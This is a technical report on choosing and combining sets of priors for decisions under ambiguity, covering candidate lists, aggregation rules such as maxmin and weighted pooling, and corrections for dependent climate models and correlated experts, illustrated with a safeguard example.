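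When the listed candidates give only a lower bound on the range, the maxmin value calculated from them is an upper bound for every option, because adding missing members can lower a minimum but never raise it. A decision maker can't correct for this by subtracting the same safety margin from every option, because a missing member may hurt one option far more than another, as with camps D and E in the safeguard example.

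### Varying one model on purpose

Some research groups explore uncertainty deliberately. Climate models can't represent individual clouds, for example, so modellers use simplified formulas with adjustable parameters. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, researchers run one model many times with different values of these parameters.

Stainforth and colleagues show results from 408 versions of a single model, in which doubling carbon dioxide changes winter rainfall around the Mediterranean by anywhere from -28% to +20%. A few versions in experiments of this kind also have the high climate sensitivities that the ensembles of opportunity lacked in 2007. The method therefore produces candidates that no group would have submitted as its best guess.

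However, all the versions share the original model's structure, so if the original lacks a process, changing the parameters won't add it. Tebaldi and Knutti therefore want both ensembles of many versions of one model, to explore its parameters, and ensembles of many different models, to explore their structures.

Deliberate sampling doesn't turn frequencies into probabilities either. Stainforth and colleagues point out that modellers can describe the same process by the speed at which ice falls through a cloud or by its inverse, the time the ice stays there. Suppose the speed ranges from 0.5 to 2 in some unit and the time is one divided by the speed, so it also ranges from 0.5 to 2. A third of the versions have a speed below 1 if researchers sample speeds evenly, but two thirds do if they sample times evenly. The end points are the same either way, but the share of versions near each end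 depends on which quantity the researchers chose to sample. This matters little for maxmin, which uses only the worst case. In the smooth ambiguity model, giving each version equal weight would let that arbitrary choice affect the decision.

### Lists from publications and from combinations

A decision maker can also collect published estimates. Millner and colleagues took their candidates from a 2009 collation by Malte Meinshausen and others, which contained 20 probability distributions for climate sensitivity. With estimates in this form, the decision maker doesn't have to convert a model's output into a distribution. The 20 distributions come from fewer than 20 studies, because some researchers published two results from different starting assumptions.

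One curve comes from Stainforth's 2005 experiment, the source of the 408 versions. Stainforth and colleagues later wrote that there is no reason to expect the frequencies in such an ensemble to match real-world probabilities. Anyone compiling published curves should therefore check whether each one was meant to represent probabilities.

A list drawn from the literature omits anything unpublished, and this one covers only climate sensitivity. Millner and colleagues mostly treat the economic side as known, yet they find that the effect of ambiguity aversion on the value of cutting emissions depends heavily on how much damage they assume at high temperatures. A list of climate sensitivities would leave out any disagreement among experts about that damage.

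Risk Management Solutions (RMS) built its 13 hurricane models differently, by combining methods. The firm keeps the details private, so *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, by Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, reconstructs the design from published descriptions. Two forecasting methods, with the variants described earlier, give twelve models. The Shift versions use tree rings to estimate how often the Atlantic moves between busy and quiet periods. The thirteenth model assumes that hurricane frequency is constant over time. RMS includes it for comparison, and the firm's certification for the American market is based on it.

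Anyone who knows the components of a design like this can see which assumptions the builders varied. The design includes every combination of components, including any that no research group would have thought worth funding. It leaves out every alternative to an assumption that the builders held fixed. For instance, a third explanation of the quiet 1970s and 1980s would be missing from all 13 models. The models also forecast only how often hurricanes reach the coast, while an insurer's losses depend on that and on how well buildings withstand the hurricanes.

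### Candidates that nobody has built

A set of priors can allow for missing candidates by including a catch-all member that stands for "none of the above". But every rule in this report requires an expected utility from each member, and the catch-all has no probabilities of its own, so someone has to make them up.

Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, do something similar without adding a member. They assume that the real climate may differ from the average model by more than the models differ from one another:

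standard deviation of the real climate around the average model = κ × standard deviation among the models

The factor κ is at least 1 and allows for errors that all the models share and for processes that none of them includes. Suppose the models' projections average 3°C of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Leaving other sources of variation aside, the 95% range is about 2.0°C to 4.0°C if κ is 1, and 1.8°C to 4.2°C if κ is 1.2. The value of κ for the future is a judgement, because there are no future observations to compare with the models.

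The adjustment also widens the range equally in both directions, which may be wrong. In 2007 Stainforth and colleagues saw no indication that the missing processes would substantially reduce climate change, but they saw a growing number of plausible mechanisms that could make it worse. A wider range also cannot introduce a new subject of disagreement. No matter how far the government stretches the probabilities of camps A to D, it will not reach camp E's cost of 25.

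A deliberate search can find such candidates. Stainforth and colleagues compare the problem to that of a lifelong resident of Spain visiting South Africa, who may expect different speed limits but still assume that cars drive on the right. Asking people who have been there would help. Stainforth and colleagues worry that climate modellers may be worse off, because they may have thought of the equivalent of driving on the left and ignored it.

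The easiest omissions to find are those that somebody has already thought of. Dunne and colleagues, for example, note that CMIP6-era models represent the interaction of land and ice too poorly to project the collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet. They suggest that modelling centres look for gaps in the results of the automatic evaluations, such as untested combinations of sensitivity to carbon dioxide and to aerosols, and contribute simulations to fill them. A decision maker could also ask each group for a version of its model that fits the data about as well but gives as different a forecast as possible. No search is complete. A real central bank in 1960 could not have listed the Lucas–Sargent model, because nobody had invented it yet.

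In 2009 the philosopher Gregor Betz proposed counting an outcome as possible in climate scenarios until someone shows that it conflicts with what is known. A stricter rule would count it as possible only when someone has shown that it is, for example by producing it in a credible model. Betz's rule suits ensembles of opportunity, where an outcome may be absent only because nobody looked for it.

The objection is that the rule may admit too much. Suppose the government starts with camps A, B and C and adds every probability of catastrophe that nobody has refuted, up to 100%. The worst expected loss is then 100 without the safeguard and 24 with it, so maxmin favours the safeguard. If nobody can refute a safeguard cost of 90 either, the worst loss with the safeguard is 110, and maxmin rejects it. In both cases the most extreme unrefuted figures determine the decision, and the three camps have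 no influence on it.

Part of the difficulty comes from applying a test for outcomes to probabilities. Camps A, B and C already agree that the catastrophe is possible. Giving it a probability of 100% is a much stronger claim, and failing to rule out the catastrophe is no evidence for that claim. Betz's rule is therefore more useful for deciding which states of the world the priors should cover than which priors to admit.

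### Keeping a record of the list

Whoever draws up the list can make its gaps visible by keeping a short record:

1. Write down everything the decision depends on before looking for candidates. For the safeguard, this is the probability of the catastrophe, the cost of the safeguard and how far it reduces the loss.
2. For each candidate, note who proposed it, when, and whether it came from an open call, a publication, a combination of methods or a deliberate search. Note any conditions it had to meet and any other candidate it borrows from.
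3. List the groups that could have contributed but did not, with the reason if anyone knows it.
4. List the assumptions that all the candidates share and the processes that all of them leave out.
5. For each known omission, invent a rough stand-in and recalculate the decision. Search hardest where the decision changes.
6. Date the list, and log every later addition with the reason for it.

In the safeguard example, the fourth step shows that all five camps assume the safeguard cuts the loss from 100 to 20. For the fifth step, a stand-in could share camp D's probability of 20% and the usual cost of 4, but assume that the safeguard does not work at all. Its expected loss is 20 without the safeguard and 24 with it. Adding this stand-in to camps A to D raises the worst expected loss with the safeguard from 8 to 24, while the worst without it stays at 20, so the maxmin choice changes from adopting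 the safeguard to rejecting it. Before relying on those four camps, the government should find out whether any expert holds the stand-in's view.

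## Turning the camps' opinions into priors

A camp on the list is not yet a prior. Its members rarely agree on one figure, so someone has to decide whether the camp contributes a best estimate or a range, and whether averages of different camps count as members too. (A camp that offers arguments but no probabilities contributes nothing until somebody translates its view into numbers.)

### A best estimate or a range

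Some experts can report only a range. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille point out in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (2010) that standard statistical methods may yield a confidence set, and an expert who shrinks that set to a single distribution loses the confidence attached to it.

The width of a range also depends on how the experts' opinions are collected. *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (Roussos 2020) describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and may revise their own over several rounds. The summary gives the median and the interquartile range, which is the middle half of the answers. Experts outside that range have to defend their figures. Critics complain that when participants know who the others are, they often move towards the supposed leaders rather than the best arguments. A narrow range may therefore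 reflect deference as much as knowledge.

The average also depends on how the camps are grouped. In the safeguard example, camps B, C and D put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 3% and 20%, so the equally weighted average is 8%. If the government treats B and C as one camp with a range of 1–3%, the equally weighted average of that camp and D is 10.5–11.5%.

### Averaging with a set of weights

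A weighted average of several priors, called a linear opinion pool, gives the decision maker a single prior that doesn't show the experts' disagreement. Keeping every prior shows the disagreement but not how many experts hold each view. If nine experts put the probability of an event at 40% and one puts it at 10%, the range is 10–40%, the same as if nine had said 10% and one had said 40%.

Crès and colleagues propose something in between. The decision maker chooses a set of weightings, Λ, and admits every average that those weightings produce:

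C = { w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ : w in Λ, each pᵢ in Cᵢ }

Here Cᵢ is the set of priors that expert i reports, pᵢ is one prior from it, and w is a list of weights that add up to one. If Λ allows each of the ten experts between 5% and 15% of the weight, the first panel gives a range of 35.5–38.5% and the reversed panel gives 11.5–14.5%, so the range now depends on how many experts are on each side.

Suppose a low camp puts the probability of catastrophe at 1–3% and a high camp puts it at 10–20%. With equal weights, the combined range runs from 5.5% (the average of 1% and 10%) to 11.5% (the average of 3% and 20%). If the weights can vary, the bottom of the range comes from giving the low camp the most weight Λ allows, and the top from giving it the least. The last two columns apply maxmin to the safeguard, at its usual cost of 4.

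| Weight on the low camp | Resulting set | Worst loss without / with the safeguard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5–11.5% | 11.5 / 6.3 | Adopt |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4.6–13.2% | 13.2 / 6.6 | Adopt |
| 0 to 1 | 1–20% | 20 / 8 | Adopt |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1–4.7% | 4.7 / 4.9 | Reject |
| 1 | 1–3% | 3 / 4.6 | Reject |

The government doesn't need to see the camps' priors to apply this rule. Each camp can report its own maxmin value for each option, and the government can then take the lowest weighted average of those values over the weights in Λ. Crès and colleagues prove that this simpler procedure gives every option the same value as the rule.

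Their main theorem derives the rule from a stronger version of the usual Pareto condition, which requires the decision maker to respect the experts' unanimous judgements. If every expert values an option at least as highly as the average of their own values for several other options, the decision maker must also value it at least as highly as the average of his or her own values for them. The usual condition applies only when there is a single other option.

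Suppose one expert thinks state 1 has a probability of at least 50%, and another thinks it has at most 50%. A decision maker who adopts exactly 50%, the only figure they share, never contradicts a unanimous preference but is more certain than either expert. The stronger condition rules this out. Take one bet that pays 1 in state 1 and another that pays 1 in state 2. Each expert values one bet at 0.5 and the other at 0, so for each expert the average value equals a sure 0.25. The decision maker values both bets at 0.5, so the average is 0.5, which breaks the condition.

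The theorem also assumes that everyone uses maxmin and shares one utility function, so it does not cover camps that disagree about how bad a given outcome would be.

### Choosing the weights is choosing the members

The government can list a camp but still effectively exclude it by setting the limit on its weight too low. In the fourth row of the table, the high camp can have up to a tenth of the weight, but the decision is the same as in the fifth row, where it has none. The camp can change the decision only if the limit is about 12% or higher.

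A camp can also contribute to the set without its own view being in it. With equal weights the set runs from 5.5% to 11.5%, so it includes none of the low camp's probabilities. Three quarters of that range lies between 3% and 10%, where neither camp puts the probability. The set includes every prior the camps report only when Λ allows all weightings.

Crès and colleagues say that Λ may reflect both the decision maker's knowledge of the experts' reliability and their aversion to uncertainty. Two governments with the same advice and the same view of the experts could therefore choose different sets. If a ministry publishes only the final range, it presents a judgement about caution as though it were evidence. Publishing the camps' ranges and Λ separately would avoid this. Roussos cautiously recommends linear pooling, but shows that even when track records set the weights, the choice of scoring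 rule involves value judgements.

### Rival rules for combining sets

Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, derives the same formula in a different way. Crès and colleagues consider one panel with one collection of opinions, whereas Hill looks for a rule that works whatever the experts report. Hill assumes only the usual Pareto condition and weak independence, which requires the decision maker to give an option the same value in two situations if every expert does. Exactly one closed and convex Λ then exists, and it stays the same whatever the experts report. A government that follows Hill's version has to fix Λ before it hears the experts' answers, so it can't adjust the weights to get a decision it prefers.

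Hill's proof requires at least three states of the world, but the safeguard decision with camps A to D has only two, catastrophe or no catastrophe. With two states, another rule also meets both conditions. It averages the lowest and highest of the camps' lower limits, does the same with their upper limits, and ignores the limits in between. Admitting camp E, with its rival cost, adds states and so rules out this alternative.

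Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud separate conflict between experts from imprecision within each expert's opinion. Suppose the two experts on one panel agree but are imprecise, both reporting 1–20%. On a second panel, the experts are precise but disagree, one reporting exactly 1% and the other exactly 20%. When Λ allows all weightings, both panels yield 1–20%. With weights between 0.4 and 0.6, the first panel still yields 1–20%, but the second yields 8.6–12.4%. A narrower Λ therefore reduces the effect of conflict but not of imprecision.

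In Gajdos and Vergnaud's model, the decision maker compares options paired with two experts' sets of priors. They treat the experts symmetrically, so the possible weights for each are centred on one half. They also define when one decision maker is more averse to conflict than another. According to Hill, their rule can also transform each expert's set before averaging, which lets the decision maker discount imprecision separately.

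Other economists limit the final set without fixing a formula. In 2016 Eric Danan and colleagues showed that if society respects unanimous preferences wherever people agree about the value of the outcomes, its set of priors must lie within the mixtures of its members' priors. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show why this may be too permissive. Suppose a reform brings a utility of 30 in a good state and −70 in a bad one, so it is worthwhile if the good state is at least 70% likely. Ann puts that probability at 60–80% and Bob puts it at 20–30%, so neither can conclude that the reform is worthwhile. But 80% lies within the mixtures of their priors, so the condition allows society to adopt that figure alone and go ahead with the reform.

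Kurata and Nakamura therefore add a lower limit: whichever prior one takes from each person, the final set must contain some average of them. For the low and high camps, this means including at least one probability between 3% and 10%. The rule stops a government from selecting convenient figures within a camp's range, but not from dropping a camp. The government may not use only 1–2%, because no average of 3% and 10% falls there, but it may still ignore the high camp and use the low camp's full range of 1–3%.

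Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a more inclusive rule in 2014. According to *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025), they worry that biases have distorted people's beliefs in different ways, and they count every mixture of those beliefs as reasonable. Their planner prefers one policy to another only if it does better under every mixture. For camps A to D the mixtures run from 0.1% to 20%, and the safeguard is worthwhile only above 5%, so the planner can't rank the two options. Leaving out the mixtures wouldn't help, because the four camps themselves disagree about which option is better. The rule doesn't require the planner to choose weights, but it often fails to settle which policy is better.

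### The case against mixtures

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes structured models, which have a scientific motivation, from unstructured ones, which are probability distributions with no theory behind them. They write that a hybrid of two structured models "can only be less well motivated than either of them". For instance, an equal mixture of Shift and Active Baseline hurricane forecasts follows from neither explanation of the quiet 1970s and 1980s.

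One can defend the mixture as a description of the decision maker's uncertainty about whom to believe, rather than as a theory of hurricanes. Crès and colleagues suggest reading each weight as the probability that the corresponding expert is right. This reading is a good reason to use averages in a decision, but not to list them beside the camps' opinions as if someone held them.

The extra listing is harmless under maxmin but can matter in the smooth ambiguity model. With two equally weighted priors of 1% and 20% and θ = 0.2, going without the safeguard is equivalent to a sure loss of 16.6. If the government adds their average, 10.5%, as a third prior and weights all three equally, the equivalent sure loss falls to 15.3, even though no new camp has appeared.

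Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also address the possibility that every camp is wrong. Their decision maker considers all probability distributions, including those that no camp proposes, but penalises each by its distance from the nearest structured model. In the most tractable version the value of an option is

V(a) = min over p of [ expected utility of a under p + τ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) ]

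where Q is the set of structured models, R is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and τ sets the size of the penalty. A smaller τ means a greater fear that the models are wrong. As τ grows without limit, the rule becomes maxmin over Q.

With camps A, B and C, the government rejects the safeguard under plain maxmin. Suppose instead that τ is 100. Without the safeguard, the worst distribution raises camp C's probability of catastrophe from 3% to 7.8%. The expected loss is then 7.8, and subtracting a penalty of 2.7 leaves about 5.0. With the safeguard, the catastrophe causes a loss of only 20, so the probability rises only to 3.6% and the adjusted loss is 4.7. The government therefore adopts the safeguard, as it did when it admitted camp D. Fear of misspecification can partly make up for a missing camp, though someone has to choose τ.

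Under this rule, a mixture counts as slightly worse than the average of its parts. At the same τ, the adjusted loss without the safeguard is 1.7 at a probability of 1% and 29.5 at 20%, which average 15.6. At the mixture's probability of 10.5%, it is 16.6. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this aversion to model hybridization. But the mixture is still better than the worse of its two parts, so adding it to Q changes no decision. For this reason, they describe the relative entropy version as neutral towards hybrids, while under other penalties hybrids can lower an option's value.

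A hybrid can also be formed by logarithmic pooling, which the paper on *bayprior* (2026), software for eliciting experts' priors, describes. This method raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product. With equal weights on 1% and 20%, it gives 4.8%, whereas the arithmetic average is 10.5%. These figures fall on either side of the safeguard's 5% threshold, so the two methods lead to opposite decisions. The software also measures the overlap between experts' distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. When the overlap is low, its documentation advises reporting the disagreement separately because pooling may hide it.

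### Why a planner might choose a single camp

Mudekereza applies the same misspecification rule to a planner who maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. The planner may adopt any set of priors that are mixtures of those people's beliefs. According to the main theorem, a planner who worries about misspecification never aggregates the beliefs and instead adopts one person's prior.

The proof has three steps:

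1. The planner picks the set of priors under which the best available policy has the highest value.
2. Removing priors never lowers an option's value, so a single prior does at least as well as any set that contains it.
3. A mixture never does better than the better of its two parts, so the best single prior is one that somebody already holds.

The result comes from the first step. Applied to camps A to D, it selects A, because a catastrophe probability of 0.1% gives the lowest expected loss, 0.1 without the safeguard. The planner therefore adopts A's forecast because it is the most reassuring. Mudekereza notes that a planner who uses plain maxmin also ends up with one prior under this selection rule, so fear of misspecification isn't needed to eliminate the others. If the set is information from outside, as it should be for public decisions, the planner shouldn't choose it based on the welfare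 expected under it. The theorem is then a reason to reject the selection rule, not to give up on combining camps.

Mudekereza restores aggregation with a stronger Pareto condition that applies even when people value outcomes differently. The result requires sufficiently diverse tastes and limits the planner to priors that everyone with a positive weight in the social utility finds plausible. The low and high camps share no such prior, so the planner would have to give one of them no weight. If each person's set of priors instead surrounds a central model and the sets touch at only one point, the planner adopts that point, which is a mixture of the central models.

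This version rewards overconfidence, because people with narrower sets get more weight and someone who is certain of a single prior decides for everyone. Other rules reward exaggeration. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) shows that people may overstate their beliefs to pull a public decision towards them. With equal weights on the two camps, the high camp could raise the top of the combined range from 11.5% to 21.5% by reporting 40% instead of 20%. If Λ allowed all weightings, the top would rise from 20% to 40%. Limiting how far a member may be from the average would reduce the gain from exaggerating, but it would also constrain a camp that sincerely believes 40%.

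## Correcting for models and experts that share the same errors

A government that averages the camps treats each one as a separate source of information. If two camps learned from the same data or the same teachers, their shared view counts twice in the average, along with any mistake in it.

### What near-duplicates do under each rule

A near-duplicate is a member that largely repeats another because the two share code, data, training or sources. In the safeguard example, the average probability of catastrophe across camps A to D is 6.025%. The safeguard is worthwhile above 5%, so the government adopts it. Suppose A and B each split into two institutes that keep the same data, methods and figures, and all four send in an opinion. With C and D, there are now six entries. Their average is 4.2%, so the government rejects the safeguard.

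| Rule | Loss without / with the safeguard, A to D | Loss without / with, A and B counted twice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.0 / 5.2 | 4.2 / 4.8 | Changes to reject |
| Smooth, θ = 0.1, equal weights | 10.0 / 5.3 | 7.7 / 5.0 | Still adopt |
| Maxmin | 20 / 8 | 20 / 8 | Still adopt |

The smooth ambiguity model is less sensitive to copies here because aversion to ambiguity gives extra weight to D. At θ = 0.1, the government would reject the safeguard only if the set included six copies each of A and B. Copies never matter under plain maxmin, but they can under the rule of Crès and colleagues, which applies maxmin to a set of weighted averages. If each entry may receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the weight, the highest average is 8.8% for the four camps but only 6.1% for the six entries.

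Maxmin does not protect against an error that all members of the set share. Suppose the government consults only A, B and C, and all three take their figures from one register of near misses. As before, the government rejects the safeguard. If the register missed half of the incidents, the camps' probabilities should have been 0.2%, 2% and 6%. The worst losses would then be 6 without the safeguard and 5.2 with it, so the government should have adopted it. Comparing the camps does not reveal the error, because it halves all three estimates and leaves them as far apart in relative terms as before.

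### Family trees of climate models

Modelling groups borrow code from one another, and some submit several versions of one model to CMIP. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, looked for the effects in the models' output. They measured how surface temperature or precipitation varies over space and time in control runs, then grouped the models by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two most similar models or groups until all the models form a single tree. They found strong similarities between models from the same institution, models that share an atmospheric component, and successive versions of the same model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman took the same approach in 2013. According to a review by Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, both studies found that models with shared components tend to produce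 similar output.

Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the models' ancestry through their code instead. Eos, a geoscience magazine, reports that their genealogy covers 167 models, 114 of them from CMIP. They found 12 main families. They focused on the code for atmospheric physics because the treatment of clouds probably contributes most to uncertainty about climate sensitivity. Some families have grown quickly. The CCM family had 3 configurations in CMIP3, 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6, according to the *Supplement for 'Climate model code genealogy'*.

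Models that share code also tend to project similar warming, according to *Climate model genealogy and its relationship to modelled climate properties* (2024), the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's summary of work by Kuma and colleagues. When they weighted the models by family or code, part of the difference in average climate sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6 disappeared, so some of that difference reflects which families had submitted more models.

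A model's ancestry is hard to trace in detail. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Boé, who counted the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea-ice components that models had in common. Even one identical component made two models' results measurably closer. But Boé had to use version numbers to decide which components were identical, and modelling groups don't number their versions consistently. Knowing that models are related also doesn't establish how much to reduce their weights.

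### The effective number of models

*On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) estimated how many independent models 24 models from CMIP3 were equivalent to. Pennell and Reichler mapped each model's errors in 35 climate quantities, such as precipitation and cloud cover, averaged over 1979 to 1999. Different models' error maps looked alike. For winter precipitation, each model's map had a correlation of between 0.52 and 0.81 with the average error map.

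They then removed from each map the part that matched the average map and correlated what was left for every pair of models. One of their two methods uses the eigenvalues of the resulting table of correlations, which measure how much of the variation lies in each independent direction:

effective number = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue. If all the maps are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the effective number equals the number of models. If all the maps are identical, only one eigenvalue is above zero and the effective number is 1. With two identical models and two unrelated ones, the eigenvalues are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the effective number is 16/6, or about 2.7.

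By this method, the 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent models. The other method, which uses the scatter of correlations between distant places, gave about 9. The estimates for single quantities ranged from about 3 to 15. Pennell and Reichler extrapolated their curves and estimated that a 25th model would add 1–1.5% to the information in the ensemble, compared with 4.2% if the models were independent.

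Models from the same centre explain little of this. When Pennell and Reichler removed six models that had close siblings, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. Errors that all the models share matter much more. If the average error map is left in, the eigenvalue method gives an effective number of only three to four.

These figures describe errors in simulating the recent climate. Pennell and Reichler think it reasonable to suspect that similar models also give too narrow a range of projections, but they did not test this.

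### Why many correlated sources can be worth only two

The eigenvalue formula measures variety. Someone who averages several sources also needs to know how precise the average is. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are together equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If n sources are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ, the equivalent number is

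n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If n sources each have error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of k independent sources has error variance σ²/k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives the formula k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Number of sources | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
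| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the sources' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, twenty sources are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Half of the variance of each source's error comes from an error they all share. Averaging cancels the other half but not the shared error, so adding more sources can never provide the equivalent of more than 2 independent ones. For a correlation of ρ, the limit is 1/ρ.

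The eigenvalue formula gives a different answer for the same twenty sources, about 3.5. With equal correlations, the formula reduces to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²). An "effective number" therefore means little unless the user knows which formula produced it.

Experts often agree closely. In an exercise described in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009), 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76–0.79 in medicine, 0.82–0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84–0.97 in sports forecasting. If the errors of the 13 forecasters were also correlated at 0.6, the group would be worth 1.6 independent forecasters. But good forecasts correlate partly because they all follow the truth, so this calculation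 can't simply use the correlation between forecasts in place of the correlation between errors.

The correction can reverse a decision. Suppose 20 experts put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, while two others, who worked separately from them and from each other, put it at 20%. With one vote per expert, the average is 2.7%, and the government rejects the safeguard. If the errors of the 20 have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 1.9 independent experts. The average rises to 10.7%, and the government adopts the safeguard. A correlation of about 0.09 would be enough to reverse the decision, assuming all 22 experts are equally accurate.

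A less accurate expert can therefore be the better addition. Broomell and Budescu present a 1978 formula by Robin Hogarth for the correlation between a group's average forecast and the outcome:

√n × v / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

where v is the average correlation between one expert's forecast and the outcome, and r is the average correlation between two experts' forecasts. Suppose the first expert's forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. Adding an equally good expert whose forecasts correlate at 0.8 with the first expert's raises the group's figure to 0.63. Adding a weaker expert, at 0.5, whose forecasts correlate at only 0.3 with the first expert's raises it to 0.68.

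### What independence means

Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, object that climate researchers often discuss independence without defining it. One common interpretation is that models scatter independently around the truth. This does not hold, because the models' errors are strongly related and the ensemble average has a persistent bias however many models it includes. If it did hold, the average would get ever closer to the truth as groups added models, and 19 CMIP3 models would give a 95% interval for climate sensitivity of 3.2 ± 0.3°C.

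Annan and Hargreaves apply the same reasoning to Pennell and Reichler's estimate of about eight effective models. If eight estimates scatter independently around the truth, all eight fall on the same side of it once in 128 times. The CMIP3 models' range of 2.1–4.4°C would then have about a 99% chance of containing the true climate sensitivity. Annan and Hargreaves find that much confidence unrealistic, given the limitations common to all climate models. Pennell and Reichler removed the average error before counting, so their estimate can't show how far the whole ensemble is from the truth.

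Under another interpretation, the real climate is one more draw from the distribution that produced the models. Abramowitz and colleagues explain that even models built in isolation should then have errors that correlate at 0.5, because researchers calculate every error by subtracting the same observations. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, any number of such models can give no more information than two models with uncorrelated errors. Each model's error combines its own distance from the centre of the distribution with reality's distance from the centre, and averaging more models removes only the part that comes from the models' own distances.

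Annan and Hargreaves start from the statistical definition, in which two events are independent if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. To apply it to models, they consider a researcher who has the outputs of a whole ensemble, with the names removed, and tries to identify which output came from a particular model. The researcher then learns the output of a second, named model. If this doesn't change the researcher's prediction, the two models are independent for that researcher. Independence therefore depends on what the researcher knows, so someone who doesn't know that two models share code may reasonably call them independent.

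Two tests used 25 CMIP3 simulations, which included nine pairs of sibling models, each pair from one institution. In the first, the task was to identify a model's output among 24 unnamed ones, given its sibling's output. Random guessing gives the right output a probability of 0.04, and a simple rule that favours outputs close to the sibling's raised this to about 0.09. The second test predicted a model's output by moving 40% of the way from the ensemble average towards its sibling's output. This reduced the error by about 10% compared with using the average alone.

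The second test also gives a weight. If the best prediction of one model moves a share α of the way towards its sibling, each of the two should get weight 1 / (1 + α), compared with 1 for an unrelated model. An exact copy has an α of 1, so each copy counts as half. For the CMIP3 pairs, α is 0.4 and the weight is about 0.7. A general statistical result gives weights of the same form. When equally accurate sources are averaged, the best weight for each member of a pair with correlation ρ is 1 / (1 + ρ). *From Many to One* (Cressie, Bertolacci and Zammit-Mangion, 2021) applies this result to model comparisons.

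Correcting for pairs of near-identical models may make little difference in a large ensemble. Annan and Hargreaves imagine 15 independent models, then add near-copies of eight of them, raising the weight of each of those eight to 1.4. The effective size of the ensemble, calculated from the weights, falls only from 15 to 14.6. Copies matter more when the ensemble has few members, as in the safeguard example, or when most of the copies come from one family.

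### Weighting by performance and independence

Benjamin Sanderson, Reto Knutti and others developed a method that weights climate models by their accuracy as well as their independence. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, applied it to 33 CMIP6 models. The weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²))

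where Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model j, and the sum covers all the other models. The constants σ_D and σ_S determine what counts as close. The calculation has five steps:

1. Measure Dᵢ by comparing maps of temperature and air pressure for 1980 to 2014. Brunner and colleagues used the pattern and variability of both, and the trend in temperature.
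2. Measure Sᵢⱼ by comparing the models' maps of average temperature and pressure with each other.
3. Choose σ_D by treating each model in turn as if it were the real climate. The chosen value is the smallest for which 80% of these stand-ins fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted forecast. A smaller σ_D would concentrate the weight on a few models and make the forecast overconfident.
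4. Choose σ_S with the help of repeated runs of the same model, which the method should recognise as copies. If σ_S is too small, every model looks independent, and if it is too large, they all look like copies. Either way the correction disappears.
5. Calculate the weights and rescale them to add up to one.

A model whose distance from observations equals σ_D scores 0.37 in the numerator, and one twice as far away scores 0.02. An exact copy of a model adds 1 to the denominator, which halves the weight, and a very different model adds almost nothing.

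Choosing the maps involves a compromise. The past temperature trend is the best single predictor of future warming in these models, but it varies as much between runs of one model as between models, so weighting by the trend alone would favor some models partly by chance.

Brunner and colleagues tested the method by using 27 CMIP5 models in place of observations and checking the weighted forecasts against those models' own projections. Skill rose by 17% on average. They then used real observations to project warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100.

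| Emissions | Average warming, equal weights | Average warming, weighted | Likely (66%) range, weighted | Change in width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2°C | 1.0°C | 0.7–1.4°C | −24% |
| High | 4.1°C | 3.7°C | 3.1–4.6°C | −13% |

The averages fell because some models that project strong warming reproduce the past poorly and so get low performance weights. The drop is therefore not evidence that near-duplicate models had inflated the forecast.

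These weights matter for averages and for the second-order weights in the smooth ambiguity model, but not for maxmin over the separate models.

### One model per institution, or a selected subset

A simpler correction is to keep one model from each institution, which requires neither observations nor a measure of distance between models. Abramowitz and colleagues recommend this as the best choice when nobody knows what the ensemble will be used for, and report that it roughly matched more detailed methods for CMIP5. They add that users should remove near-copies submitted by different institutions, and keep several models from one institution if they differ substantially.

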